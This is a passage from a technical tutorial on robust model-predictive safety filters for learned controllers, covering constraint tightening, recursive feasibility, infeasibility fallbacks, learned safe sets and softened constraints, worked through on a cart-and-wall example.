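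Some of that extra braking is unavoidable. The robust version of the maximal control-invariant set, p + kv ≤ 10 + 0.45k² for every k, gives the mildest first action after which some controller could still stay safe against every disturbance. Here the inequality for k = 3 is the binding one, and it gives −0.66. The disturbance therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference, and the remaining third, from −0.66 to −0.77, comes from assuming this particular K.

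All the margins in the table scale with the disturbance bound. At |w| ≤ 1/3, the correction would need the entire motor range, leaving none for planning.

### Why a plan still exists one step later

The disturbance-free proof of recursive feasibility reused the rest of the old plan. That plan can't be reused unchanged here, because the machine reaches x₁ + δ, for some disturbance δ in W, rather than the planned state x₁. The new proof adjusts the rest of the plan with the correction rule and shows that the adjusted plan stays within the new margins.

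Let x₀, …, x_N and u₀, …, u_(N−1) be the plan found at the present step. The candidate for the next step is

```
x'_i = x_(i+1) + Φ^i δ             i = 0, …, N−1
u'_i = u_(i+1) + K Φ^i δ           i = 0, …, N−2
```

The trajectory x' starts at the measured state, x'₀ = x₁ + δ. It also satisfies the model, because applying u'_i at x'_i leads to x_(i+2) + Φ^(i+1) δ, which is x'_(i+1).

For the limits, write out the recursion for the error sets. It gives

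```
E_(i+1) = E_i ⊕ Φ^i W
```

so the margin at step i+1 equals the margin at step i plus room for one disturbance that is i steps old. The old plan kept x_(i+1) far enough from the constraints to absorb anything in E_(i+1). The candidate uses up Φ^i δ of that room, and what remains is enough to absorb anything in E_i. That is the margin the new problem demands at step i. The same argument with K in front covers the actions.

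The candidate still lacks its last action, and its last state, x_N + Φ^(N−1) δ, may lie slightly outside S_N. The designer must therefore choose S_N to meet two conditions. First, S_N must lie inside X ⊖ E_N. Second, for every x in S_N and every δ in W, some action in U ⊖ K E_(N−1) must take the state x + Φ^(N−1) δ into S_N. When both conditions hold, this action completes the plan, so the problem has a solution at the next step for every disturbance in W and, by induction, at every later step.

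On the cart the terminal requirement costs nothing beyond the 10 cm margin. Since Φ² = 0, the displacement is zero for any horizon of three or more, the candidate ends exactly where the old plan ended, and u = 0 holds the cart there. With numbers, from p = 4 and v = 3 under the worst gust in the first second:

| | Measured or planned now | One second later | Two seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan, position and speed | 6.61 m, 2.23 m/s | 8.44 m, 1.43 m/s | 9.52 m, 0.73 m/s |
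| Repaired plan, position and speed | 6.66 m, 2.33 m/s | 8.49 m, 1.33 m/s | 9.52 m, 0.73 m/s |
| Old action | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Repaired action | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The repaired plan brakes at the motor's limit for one second, brakes slightly more gently than the old plan for the next second, and then matches the old plan. This uses exactly the 0.2 m/s² of motor range that the old plan kept in reserve. Because the repaired plan exists, the optimiser can find either it or a plan closer to the agent's proposal.

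### A rejection that is only caution

At p = 5 and v = 3, the robust problem has no solution. Even with the hardest braking the margins allow (−1, −0.8, −0.7, −0.7), the planned cart moves through 7.5, 9.1, 9.95 and 10.1 m. The third position exceeds the 9.9 m limit by 5 cm and the fourth by 20 cm.

The state is nevertheless safe. If the cart brakes fully and the worst gust blows throughout, it decelerates at 0.9 m/s² and is at 7.55, 9.2 and 9.95 m at the whole-second checks before rolling back. Between checks it just touches 10 m. A missing solution means only that the filter cannot prove safety with its assumed correction rule.

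The firm controller from the discussion of terminal ellipses, K = (−0.75, −1.125), removes the problem. It corrects errors more slowly, so the position margin eventually rises to 0.17 m instead of 0.10 m, but it needs at most 0.21 m/s² of the motor range instead of 0.3. The motor range matters more for a cart that has to brake hard. With this K the filter finds a plan from p = 5 and v = 3 and returns −0.98. From p = 4 and v = 3 it returns −0.67, almost the best possible −0.66. The errors under this K never vanish completely, so the terminal set has to extend about 5 mm to either side of each resting point.

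Designers often pick K with a standard method such as the linear-quadratic regulator, which ignores how much room the correction leaves for the plan, so it is worth trying several gains and comparing the sets of states from which the filter finds a plan.

### Nonlinear machines

For a nonlinear model, the planned actions no longer cancel out of the error equation, so the shape of the error set E_i would depend on the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter uses a method from Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2018) that replaces the error sets with a single number per step.

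The method needs the machine to be *incrementally stabilisable*. Roughly, some controller must be able to steer the machine towards any planned trajectory from any state near it, at a guaranteed rate. As Wabersich and Zeilinger state the condition, there must be a function V(x, z), measuring the distance from the true state x to the planned state z, and a tracking controller π(x, z, u), such that for all x close enough to z

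```
c_l ‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c_u ‖x − z‖²
‖π(x, z, u) − u‖ ≤ π_max ‖x − z‖
V( f(x, π(x, z, u)), f(z, u) ) ≤ ρ V(x, z)       with ρ < 1
```

The first line makes V comparable to a squared distance, and the second limits how far the tracking controller departs from the planned action. The third is the important one. In each step without disturbance, V shrinks by the factor ρ, so the distance shrinks by √ρ. (Köhler and colleagues write ρ² for the same factor, which matters when copying a value from one paper to the other.)

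Next, scale every constraint so that it has the form aᵀx ≤ 1, with zero as a reference state. The filter replaces the 1 with 1 − ε_i, where

```
ε₀ = 0
ε_(i+1) = ε_i + (√ρ)^i ε

so   ε_i = ε (1 − (√ρ)^i) / (1 − √ρ)
```

The increments have the same role as the sets Φ^i W in the linear proof. A disturbance pushes the state away from the plan, the tracking controller reduces the deviation by √ρ per step, and after i steps the remainder fits into the difference between ε_(i+1) and ε_i. The repaired plan therefore satisfies the new limits, provided that the model error ‖e‖ at each step is at most some ê that depends on ε. Two of the conditions on ê are

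```
ê ≤ √(c_l/c_u) · ε / ‖A_x‖                     (states)
ê ≤ √(c_l/c_u) · ε / (‖A_u‖ · π_max)           (actions)
```

where the rows of A_x and A_u hold the scaled constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger's appendix prints the second bound with π_max as a multiplier, but the inequality it has to deliver requires division.

V and π must exist, but the designer never has to write them down. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a test for their existence based on linearising the model at each state and action. Köhler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the design relies on only a few scalar constants, because computing the exact tracking controller can require solving a further nonlinear optimisation. The proof gives a weaker result than the linear one because Wabersich and Zeilinger's terminal set need not be invariant, so it yields only a plan one step shorter.

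For the simulated pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. These values shrink the constraints by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at step 20, the end of the plan. The torque limit falls from 0.6 to 0.37 N m, and the terminal box shrinks from ±30 degrees to about ±19. The fraction removed, ε_i, passes 1 after step 57, or 2.85 seconds, so no plan of 58 steps exists from any state. ε_i stays below 1 at every horizon only if ε is less than 1 − √ρ, about 0.005.

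Tightening every constraint by the same percentage is also crude. At step 20, the pendulum's upper limit of 185 degrees tightens by 71 degrees and its lower limit of −60 degrees by only 23, although the same model error affects both. The amounts differ only because angles are measured from the hanging position. Köhler and colleagues instead give each constraint j its own constant c_j, so that a tube of size s tightens it by c_j·s. Their optimiser also computes s along the plan, which helps when the model is more accurate in some regions than in others.

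### Fixed, scaled and optimised tubes

The tube on the cart starts at zero width and grows. In their earlier method for linear models, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a tube of fixed width. The designer finds one set Ω that the error cannot leave, meaning that ΦΩ ⊕ W lies inside Ω, and subtracts it at every step, including the first. In return the plan no longer has to start at the measured state. It may start anywhere within Ω of it, and the machine really does apply the correction:

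```
applied action = u₀ + K (x − x₀)      with  x − x₀ ∈ Ω
```

Recursive feasibility then follows almost immediately. The next measured state lies within Ω of x₁, so the filter can keep the rest of the old plan unchanged and add one terminal action to the end.

Tightening can restrict the backup plans considerably. Wabersich and Zeilinger test this scheme on a simulated mass on a spring with an action limit of 2.5, using a model whose parameters are 20% wrong. Their published ellipse Ω and gain imply that the correction reserves 1.39 of the 2.5, which leaves every backup plan 1.11, less than half. The position loses 15% of its range. The filter still works in their simulation, and the applied action can exceed 1.11 when the correction adds to it.

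Scaled tubes, also called homothetic tubes, are an intermediate choice. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, describe the cross-section at step i as α_i S, where S is a fixed shape and the optimiser chooses the size α_i along with the plan. For a shape bounded by flat faces, one linear inequality per face guarantees that each cross-section contains everything that can come out of the one before:

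```
α_i · e_max + w_max ≤ α_(i+1)
```

In the direction of each face, e_max is how far the correction moves S and w_max is how far a disturbance reaches. Setting every α_i to 1 recovers the fixed tube. Elastic tubes size each face separately. For nonlinear models, *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) builds a scaled tube from control contraction metrics, a tool for constructing the function V and the tracking controller of the incremental condition.

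The most flexible option is to optimise the feedback as well. K then changes from one matrix to a separate gain for each pair of a planned action and an earlier or present state. Searching over these gains directly is awkward because the resulting states depend on them nonlinearly. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses system level synthesis for its filter, which searches over the matrices that map disturbances to states and actions. For a linear model, these matrices need only satisfy a linear equation, and the gains can be recovered from them afterwards. Li and colleagues also cite a predictive safety filter by Leeman and colleagues that uses this technique to reduce conservatism in linear systems.

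Optimising the feedback adds many variables to the search. With fixed feedback, a 20-step plan for the quadrotor, which has 4 inputs and 12 state variables, contains 80 numbers. Optimising the feedback adds 210 gain matrices with 48 entries each, or about 10,000 numbers. Li and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive in general for nonlinear models. Messerer and Diehl's algorithm, which optimises linear feedback along the trajectory, is an attempt to make the nonlinear case efficient.

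This comparison of the options uses the cart at p = 4 and v = 3, with N = 6. The fixed and scaled tubes use the smallest set that the error cannot leave under K = (−1, −1.5).

| Tube | What the optimiser chooses | Action returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | the plan and its starting point | −0.87 |
| Scaled | the same, and one size per step | −0.81 |
| Growing, K = (−1, −1.5) | the plan | −0.77 |
| Growing, K = (−0.75, −1.125) | the plan | −0.67 |
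| Feedback optimised online | the plan and all gains | between −0.67 and −0.66 |

The scaled tube helps little here because a single disturbance can expand it to full size. It helps more on machines whose disturbances build up over many steps. The last line follows from the two bounds already found, because the optimiser could always choose the gain in the line above and no controller can do better than −0.66.

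For a small linear system with a constant disturbance bound, the growing tube with a carefully chosen K is hard to improve on. It does all its extra computation offline, so the online problem stays the same size. Tubes that need more computation are easier to justify when no single gain suits the whole operating range, which is common in nonlinear machines. Koeln (2024) similarly describes a field in which designers often have to compromise on computation, conservatism, generality or ease of implementation.

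### Choosing ε by simulation

The formulas for ê give a safe ε from the disturbance bound, but this ε tends to be very cautious. For the cart with K = (−0.75, −1.125), V has √(c_u/c_l) = 2.3 and √ρ = 0.5, π_max is 1.35 and the largest disturbance has length 0.11. The action bound then requires ε = 0.35, which eventually shrinks every constraint by 70% and moves the wall from 10 m to 3 m. Tracking the errors exactly shows that ε = 0.15 is enough. For a nonlinear machine, the constants are harder to find and the gap between the calculated ε and a sufficient one can be wider.

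Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore suggest tuning by simulation. They fix the tightening and look for the largest model error that it can tolerate:

1. Draw starting states from which the filter finds a plan, and draw versions of the machine from the probability distribution that describes what is known about it.
2. Simulate the filter on each of these.
3. If any run violates the tightened constraints, reduce the allowed model error ê and repeat.

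They chose ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 for the pendulum this way. A designer with a fixed disturbance bound can do the reverse and increase ε until the violations stop.

A set of clean runs supports a precise but limited claim. Suppose that each simulated run has an unknown probability q of containing a violation, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − q)^n. If q were 1% or more, 299 clean runs would have a probability of at most

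```
0.99^299 = 0.0495
```

If 299 runs produce no violation, they show at 95% confidence that q is below 1%. Showing that q is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation, and each further tenfold reduction in q takes about ten times as many. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention Hoeffding's inequality as a guide to the number of samples, but it would require almost 15,000 runs to support the same 1% claim because it isn't designed for events that never occurred in the sample.

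The 299 runs have to be new, because the designer tuned ε until the earlier runs had no violations. Testing several values of ε in turn also makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes, even with new runs each time. With five candidates, the chance can approach 25%. Requiring 459 runs without a violation for each candidate brings it back to 5%. The designer can choose to allow one violation, but should decide this before testing, and it raises the requirement from 299 runs to 473.

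A violation probability per run is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a run is. In the pendulum study, an episode lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 3.5 seconds. A day of continuous operation contains about 24,700 such episodes, so a violation rate of just under 1% would mean nearly 250 violations a day.

The claim also holds only for the distribution from which the simulation draws disturbances. If the simulation draws w for the cart uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 every second, the chance that w exceeds 0.09 in three given consecutive seconds is one in 8,000. On a slight downhill slope, the cart meets a disturbance that large every second. Hundreds of runs without a violation under random gusts would therefore show almost nothing about whether the cart is safe on the slope, whereas the tube computed from |w| ≤ 0.1 covers the slope without any simulation. Designers who tune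 ε by simulation can partly address this by adding runs with constant worst-case disturbances and with an agent that always pushes towards the nearest constraint. These runs can show that a margin is too small, but they don't count towards the 299 because they aren't random draws.

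## What the filter does when the optimisation is infeasible

Even with correct margins, and with every disturbance inside W, the optimiser in a running filter sometimes returns no plan. The proof of recursive feasibility starts from a plan at the previous step. It also needs an invariant terminal set, a solver that finds a solution whenever one exists, and a model and constraints that stay the same between steps. If any of these is missing, the optimisation can fail although nothing unusual has happened to the machine. (Disturbances larger than the bound also break the proof, but they call for different remedies.)

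### Telling the causes apart

Any of these causes can produce an "infeasible" log entry, so the software should record the difference between the predicted and measured states at each step, which shows whether the disturbance stayed within W. It should also record whether the rest of the previous plan, corrected for the latest error, satisfies the constraints of a problem one step shorter. Checking this takes one pass through the model and no optimisation.

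| Cause | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| No solution at the first step | The failure comes right after the filter starts, so there is no earlier plan to correct. |
| Terminal set safe but not invariant | The full horizon fails and the horizon one step shorter succeeds. Failures recur in the same states. |
| Solver failure | The solver hits its time or iteration limit, or succeeds from another starting guess. It may fail on the shorter problem too, although the corrected plan solves it. |
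| Constraints or model changed | The failure coincides with an update. The corrected plan satisfies the old constraints and violates the new ones. |

For a quadratic program, a solver can prove that no solution exists. Solvers for nonlinear problems usually improve a starting guess in small steps, and they can stop where no small change helps. For example, a car's plan may run into the left side of an obstacle when the only free path is on the right. The solver can then report that the problem is infeasible even though a solution exists.

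If the designer changes the model or tightens a constraint during operation, the software can delay the change until the new problem has a solution. This is sound only while the old model and bound are still credible. The software cannot delay a constraint imposed by an obstacle that comes into view. When the cart is at 6.66 m and moving at 2.33 m/s, it needs another 2.7 m to stop, so if its sensors only then detect an obstacle at 9 m, no algorithm can prevent the collision.

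### No solution at the first step

If the optimisation has no solution when the filter starts, the algorithm has no earlier plan to fall back on. Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a solution at the first step. They suggest adjusting the constraint tightening or improving the model, both of which the designer has to do before the machine moves. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set may also help.

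The machine may still be safe, just as the cart was at 5 m and 3 m/s, but the filter's calculation does not establish that.

Designers can start the machine inside the terminal safe set, for instance with the cart parked or the pendulum hanging, so that the terminal controller keeps it safe even if the optimisation has no solution. If a person or another controller is already controlling the machine, the filter can solve the optimisation in the background and take over only once it has a plan.

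### Shrinking the horizon

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their fallback for terminal sets that are safe but not invariant, such as the box around the hanging pendulum. The variable `last` stores the most recent step at which the full problem had a solution:

```
at step k, with measured state x and proposal u_RL:

  if the problem with horizon N has a solution:
      last := k
      apply the first action of that solution
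  else if k < last + N:
      solve the problem with horizon N − (k − last)
      apply the first action of that solution
  else:
      apply the terminal controller κ(x)
```

The cart example without disturbances illustrates all three branches. Here N = 3 and the agent always proposes +1. The terminal set is the earlier one that is safe but not invariant, in which the cart is at or before 9.5 m and moves forwards at exactly 1 m/s. The terminal controller brakes the cart to a stop.

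| Time | State | Horizon with a solution | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m, 3 m/s | 3 | −0.75 |
| 1 s | 6.625 m, 2.25 m/s | 2 | −1 |
| 2 s | 8.375 m, 1.25 m/s | 1 | −0.25 |
| 3 s | 9.5 m, 1 m/s | none | −1, from the terminal controller |
| 4 s | 10 m, 0 m/s | 3 | −1 |

After one second, a new three-step plan would have to end at 1 m/s no farther than 9.5 m, but the best available sequence ends at 9.75 m. The rest of the first plan still solves the two-step problem. At 3 s that plan is finished, but the cart is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller stops it at the wall.

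The algorithm tries to solve the full-horizon problem again at every step, including after the handover. It succeeds at 4 s because the cart can reverse for one second and then accelerate for two, which brings it back to 9.5 m at 1 m/s. The agent's proposal can still affect the input during the fallback, because the shorter problems also minimise the distance to it. In this example, each shorter problem has only one feasible solution, so the proposal makes no difference.

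### Why the shorter problem has a solution

With disturbances, the proof again uses feedback to correct the rest of the old plan. For a linear model, S_n = S ⊖ E_n is the terminal set tightened for a horizon of n steps. The claim is that if the problem with horizon n has a solution and the machine applies the first action of that solution, then the problem with horizon n − 1 has a solution at the next step for every disturbance δ in W.

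For n of at least two, the candidate is the corrected plan x' from the proof of recursive feasibility, without an extra action at the end. That proof already covers everything except the candidate's final state:

```
x'_(n−1) = x_n + Φ^(n−1) δ

x_n ∈ S ⊖ E_n     and     E_n = E_(n−1) ⊕ Φ^(n−1) W

so   x'_(n−1) ∈ S ⊖ E_(n−1) = S_(n−1)
```

The final state therefore meets the terminal condition of the shorter problem. The candidate already has all n − 1 actions, so the proof does not require an action that keeps the state in S, and S need not be invariant.

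The same argument applies to any solution the optimiser finds for the shorter problem, so each failure of the full problem shortens the horizon by at most one step. When n = 1, the planned next state lies in S ⊖ W, so the true next state lies in S. From there the terminal controller must keep the real machine safe despite disturbances.

For nonlinear models, Wabersich and Zeilinger replace K with the tracking controller π and build the candidate one action at a time. They describe the terminal set by inequalities of the form a(x) ≤ 1, which they tighten to a(x) ≤ 1 − ε_n. This adds a condition on the largest tolerable model error:

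```
ê ≤ √(c_l/c_u) · ε / L_S
```

Here L_S limits how fast a(x) can change with the state. A further bound keeps the initial deviation small enough for π to work.

### Replaying the old plan on the cart

The cart with disturbances shows why the feedback correction matters. From 4 m and 3 m/s, the robust filter with K = (−1, −1.5) applied −0.77, and a gust of +0.1 left the cart at 6.66 m and 2.33 m/s. Feedback changes the stored actions from −0.8 and −0.7 to −1.0 and −0.6, and without further gusts the cart returns to the old plan two seconds later.

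An obvious shortcut is to store the planned actions and replay them unchanged whenever the optimiser fails. The proof does not cover this. The filter's 10 cm position margin relies on feedback, and without it the error can reach 80 cm in four seconds. The table compares the two kinds of replay after the first action:

| Position after | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 8.44 m | 9.52 m | 9.90 m |
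| Gust in the first second only, uncorrected | 8.59 m | 9.77 m | 10.25 m |
| Gust in the first second only, corrected | 8.49 m | 9.52 m | 9.90 m |
| Gust in every second, uncorrected | 8.64 m | 9.97 m | 10.70 m |
| Gust in every second, corrected | 8.54 m | 9.62 m | 10.00 m |

A single gust within the bound can push the uncorrected cart through the wall. The corrected cart reaches the wall only if the worst gust hits it every second, and even then it does not go through.

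If the optimiser works, solving again is better than replaying. With the agent still proposing +1, the five-step and six-step problems both return −0.88 at 6.66 m. This is milder than −1.0 because the optimiser doesn't have to follow K.

### When the solver itself fails

Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm can work without an explicit π only if the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. But the fallback is itself an optimisation, and a solver that has just run out of time on a 20-step problem may also fail on the 19-step one. If it does, only the stored plan is left, and following it safely requires the correction law in explicit form.

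For a linear model this takes very little computation. The software stores the planned states along with the actions, and j steps after the last successful solve it applies

```
u_j + K (x − x_j)
```

The tightened limits leave room for this correction, so the state stays inside the tube for all N steps and ends in S, where the terminal controller takes over. The software can compute this action before it calls the solver, so a safe action is ready if the solver misses its deadline or its answer fails a constraint check.

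For a nonlinear machine, the designer has to construct a correction law that the proof only assumed to exist. As a starting point, Wabersich and Zeilinger's appendix shows that the law π can take the form v + K_r(x − z) if a certain condition on the linearised model holds. Here z and v are the planned state and action. The gain K_r depends on both, so the software needs a gain for every entry of the stored plan.

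Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, use the same shrinking horizon but apply the correction law at every step, so they need no separate law when the solver fails. After the handover, their filter keeps simulating the plan under the terminal controller and steers the real system towards it. They also prove that the horizon never has to shrink if the terminal set is invariant. The terminal set in their simulation was invariant, so that example did not depend on the fallback.

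*Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which reusing old solutions worked badly. The baseline was an ordinary MPC controller with softened constraints that reused its previous solution whenever the solver found no feasible one. It collided in 71% of 100 drives through a cluttered area. On a race track with 50 random obstacle layouts, it collided in 68% of runs with a simple car model and 58% with a model that included tyre forces. Didier and colleagues attribute the collisions in the cluttered area to local optima and numerical infeasibility. A softened problem can also return a plan that already violates a constraint, and reusing that plan gives no protection.

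They addressed this by giving the solver a better starting guess. They sampled up to 100 random action sequences, used a precomputed reachability function to steer the samples away from danger, and passed a weighted average of them to the solver. This alone reduced collisions to 15% in the cluttered area, but they were still at 46% with the tyre model. Collisions fell to zero in both settings when they also made the solver's objective follow the sampled plan and started the next round of sampling from the solver's result.

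In a real-time simulation at 40 steps per second, the extra sampling raised the average computation time per step from 1.1 ms for the solver alone to 20.4 ms for the combined method. Its slowest step took 28.3 ms, longer than the 25 ms available, so even the combined method needs a stored action to apply when it misses the deadline.

### Learned safe sets that are only approximately invariant

For a robot arm, the terminal set is often a neural network's approximation of the states from which the arm can stop safely. Such a set is rarely invariant, and may not be even if it contains only safe states. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, study MPC schemes that work with weaker conditions than invariance. The paper uses these schemes to control the arm directly and leaves their use as a filter for reinforcement learning to future work, but the same constraints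 would apply in a filter.

All the schemes use the fact that a plan is safe as far as its last state in S, wherever that state lies along the horizon. The *receding-constraint* scheme tracks the position r of such a state. At the next step that state is one step closer, so the optimiser must place a state in S at position r − 1. A soft constraint also penalises plans that end outside S. Whenever a later planned state lies in S, r moves forward to that state's position.

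The *parallel-constraint* scheme solves N problems at once, each with the safe-set constraint at a different step of the plan, and applies the solution whose safe state lies furthest ahead. The third scheme keeps the constraint at the end of the plan and follows the last solution it found whenever the problem is infeasible.

Write B_j(S) for the states from which the machine can reach S in exactly j steps without breaking a constraint. Ordinary control invariance is then S ⊆ B₁(S). Lunardi and colleagues prove that each scheme is safe under a weaker condition, and they tested how often two learned sets violated it at 100,000 states near the boundary:

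| Scheme | Condition on S | Violations, 4 joints | Violations, 5 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terminal constraint | S ⊆ B₁(S) | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Receding constraint | S ⊆ B_K(S) for one K ≤ N | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Terminal constraint with replay | B_k(S) ⊆ B_N(S) for one k < N | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Parallel constraints | B_r(S) ⊆ B_(r+1)(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) for one r < N | 0.020% | 0.071% |

None of the shares is zero, so no proof strictly applies to either set. The test counted a state as a violation whenever the solver found no solution, so some violations may be solver failures.

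The condition for the receding constraint requires one K for all states in S, which corrects an error in a 2024 version of the proof. That version allowed each state its own return time of up to N steps. But the planned state in S can change each time the optimiser solves the problem, and the return time with it, so the end of the plan might never coincide with a return to S.

### Aborting to a safe stop

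Because the learned sets fail even the weaker conditions, Lunardi and colleagues add an abort procedure. It requires only that the arm can come to rest within M steps from every state in S. They encourage this by reducing the speed limit that the network predicts by a safety margin α. If the terminal-constraint problem has no solution, the procedure is:

1. The arm follows the last valid plan towards its state in S.
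2. Meanwhile, a second processor computes a path from that state to rest.
3. If the main optimiser finds a new plan into S in time, the arm continues its task. Otherwise it follows the path to rest and tries the task again from there.

With a receding constraint, the abort computation starts when r falls to L, which leaves L + 1 steps to finish it. The 2026 version uses a single solver iteration and needs only one step, so it no longer requires the second processor. Over 423 aborts, the computation averaged 1.7 ms and finished within the 5 ms control step in 99.76% of cases.

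The first tests, by La Rocca, Lunardi and colleagues, in *Safe Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, used a simulated double pendulum with a target close to its joint limits. Each controller made 100 half-second runs:

| Controller | Completed | Safely aborted | Violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Terminal constraint with abort | 63 | 28 | 9 |
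| Receding constraint with abort | 95 | 5 | 0 |

La Rocca and colleagues think the nine violations probably occurred because the solver failed to find a path to rest that existed. Moving the constraint helped mostly because it made aborts rarer, and it raised the average tracking cost by less than 1%. A run of 100 without a violation is still consistent with a true violation rate of almost 3% at 95% confidence.

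Lunardi and colleagues then ran 400 simulations per setting on a robot arm with four moving joints that had to avoid a ball and the ground. With a 15-step horizon and no terminal constraint, almost 70% of runs ended in a collision or at a joint limit. With 45 steps and a margin α above 30%, the receding-constraint scheme failed in fewer than 2% of runs. A controller whose plans all had to end at rest never failed, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15% to 18% for the schemes with learned sets.

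The receding and parallel constraints failed least often as α varied, but the replay scheme satisfies a much weaker condition than the receding one, so the conditions don't fully explain the results. The implementation also departs from the theory, because it runs one solver iteration per step and then checks joint limits and obstacles. The arm uses the previous solution if that check fails. Lunardi and colleagues left the learned set out of the check because requiring exact membership in it caused many unnecessary aborts.

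Their proofs also assume an exact model, so the replayed plans contain no feedback correction like the one the cart needed. In a test on a real six-joint arm, the receding-constraint controller followed a box in a person's hand and stayed within all joint and obstacle limits, even when the person led the arm towards the obstacles. But because joint friction was high, the controller planned each step from its own previous prediction, and the arm's built-in controller tracked the result. The test therefore didn't include replanning from a disturbed state.

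## Recovering after a disturbance larger than the assumed bound

If a disturbance exceeds the bound W, the margins may be too narrow, and the filter may be unable to follow even the stored backup plan. For example, the robust filter with K = (−1, −1.5), designed for |w| ≤ 0.1, applies −0.77 from 4 m and 3 m/s, as before, but this time a gust of +0.3 hits the cart. One second later the cart is at 6.76 m and 2.53 m/s, which is 15 cm farther and 0.3 m/s faster than planned. The next stored action is −0.8 and the correction for the error adds −0.6, so following the old plan would require −1.4, but the motor can deliver only −1.

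The tightened problem has no solution at any horizon, so shrinking the horizon doesn't help either. Even with the hardest braking the action margins allow, the cart reaches 9.92 m at the second planned step, 2 cm past the tightened limit, and it cannot stop within one or two steps.

The cart may still stay safe. If it brakes fully and no further disturbance arrives, it is at 8.79, 9.82 and 9.85 m at the whole-second checks, reaching 9.96 m between the last two before rolling back. But a steady gust of +0.1, well within the assumed bound, would carry it to 10.02 and then 10.30 m despite full braking. No controller can guarantee safety from this state, so the filter is right not to certify it. The filter must still output an action, though, and an infeasible optimisation does not provide one.

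### Softened constraints and their penalties

The usual remedy is to soften the state constraints. Write the legal states as those with c(x) ≤ 0; for the cart, c is p − 10. A softened constraint reads

```
c(x_i) ≤ ξ_i      with  ξ_i ≥ 0
```

where the optimiser chooses the slack ξ_i and pays a penalty for it. The physical limits on the action stay hard, since no penalty makes a motor stronger.

A penalty is *exact* if the optimiser uses slack only when the original constraints have no solution. Whether a penalty is exact depends on its shape near zero. Take the disturbance-free cart at 5 m and 3 m/s with N = 5, where the hard filter returned −0.80 for a proposal of +1. Raising u₀ by 0.01 brings the action 0.01 closer to the proposal and moves the third planned position 2.5 cm past the wall. If the filter adds the penalty to its usual objective, the answers are:

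| Penalty on slack ξ (in metres) | Action returned | Planned overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ξ | −0.71 | 21 cm |
| any weight above 0.4, times ξ | −0.80 | none |
| 10 ξ² | −0.79 | 2 cm |
| 100 ξ² | −0.80 | 2 mm |

A quadratic penalty is tiny for small violations, so the optimiser always accepts a small violation, whatever the weight. A linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds a threshold, here 0.4, so violations occur only when the constraints cannot all be met. The usual MPC reference is *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000). Designers often combine the two penalties, as *BP-MPC* (2023) does, and the combination is exact if the linear term is large enough. Because the threshold varies with the state, designers may be tempted to choose a very large weight, but *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in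 Model Predictive Control* shows by example that this can do harm.

A filter can avoid choosing a slack penalty weight by solving two optimization problems in sequence. The first finds the smallest total slack, regardless of the agent's proposed action. The second finds the action closest to the proposal, with the slack at each planned step limited to its value in the first solution. If the original problem has a solution, the smallest total slack is zero and the second problem reduces to the original one.

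Here is this scheme on the cart after the gust, with the tightened position limits softened, N = 6, no further disturbance and an agent that keeps proposing +1:

| Time after the gust | State | Smallest total slack | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.76 m, 2.53 m/s | 0.50 m | −1 |
| 1 s | 8.79 m, 1.53 m/s | 0.05 m | −1 |
| 2 s | 9.82 m, 0.53 m/s | 0 | −0.80 |

The first plan includes a position of 10.3 m, beyond the wall, because it still reserves part of the motor's range for corrections. The real cart never gets there. After two seconds the tightened problem has a solution again.

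### Why softening alone does not guarantee a return

The cart recovered, but the scheme does not guarantee recovery in general. Suppose a forbidden strip separates a robot in an allowed area from the terminal set. Every plan has to cross the strip, so the smallest total slack is the slack needed for one crossing. This total is the same whether the robot crosses now or in five seconds, so the optimiser can plan to cross later and do the same at every following step. The robot then never moves, even though the optimisation always has a solution.

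Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe the same gap in terms of the proof. The standard argument shifts the old plan forward by one step. If the current state satisfies the constraints and the slack lies later in the plan, the shift brings the slack one step closer without changing the total.

The terminal constraint causes a second difficulty. If it stays hard, a large disturbance can still make the problem infeasible. For example, the cart's six-step robust plan can reduce speed by at most 4.6 m/s, so the problem has no solution at 5 m/s, whatever the cart's position. If the designer softens the terminal constraint too, the plan may end in a state where the terminal controller would exceed the action limits or cause new constraint violations. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability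 Guarantees*, show that the usual stability proof fails in either case.

Their own solution, for linear models, relaxes the terminal set only as far as the action limits permit and guarantees that the machine approaches a chosen steady state. Wabersich and Zeilinger object that a controller with this goal may allow a longer violation to reach the steady state, whereas a safety filter only needs to return the machine to any state from which it has a plan.

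### The predictive control barrier function

Wabersich and Zeilinger keep the two-stage scheme and change the first problem in two places. At every time step it computes

```
h_PB(x) =  minimum over u_i, ξ_i of    α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_(N−1)‖

subject to    x₀ = x
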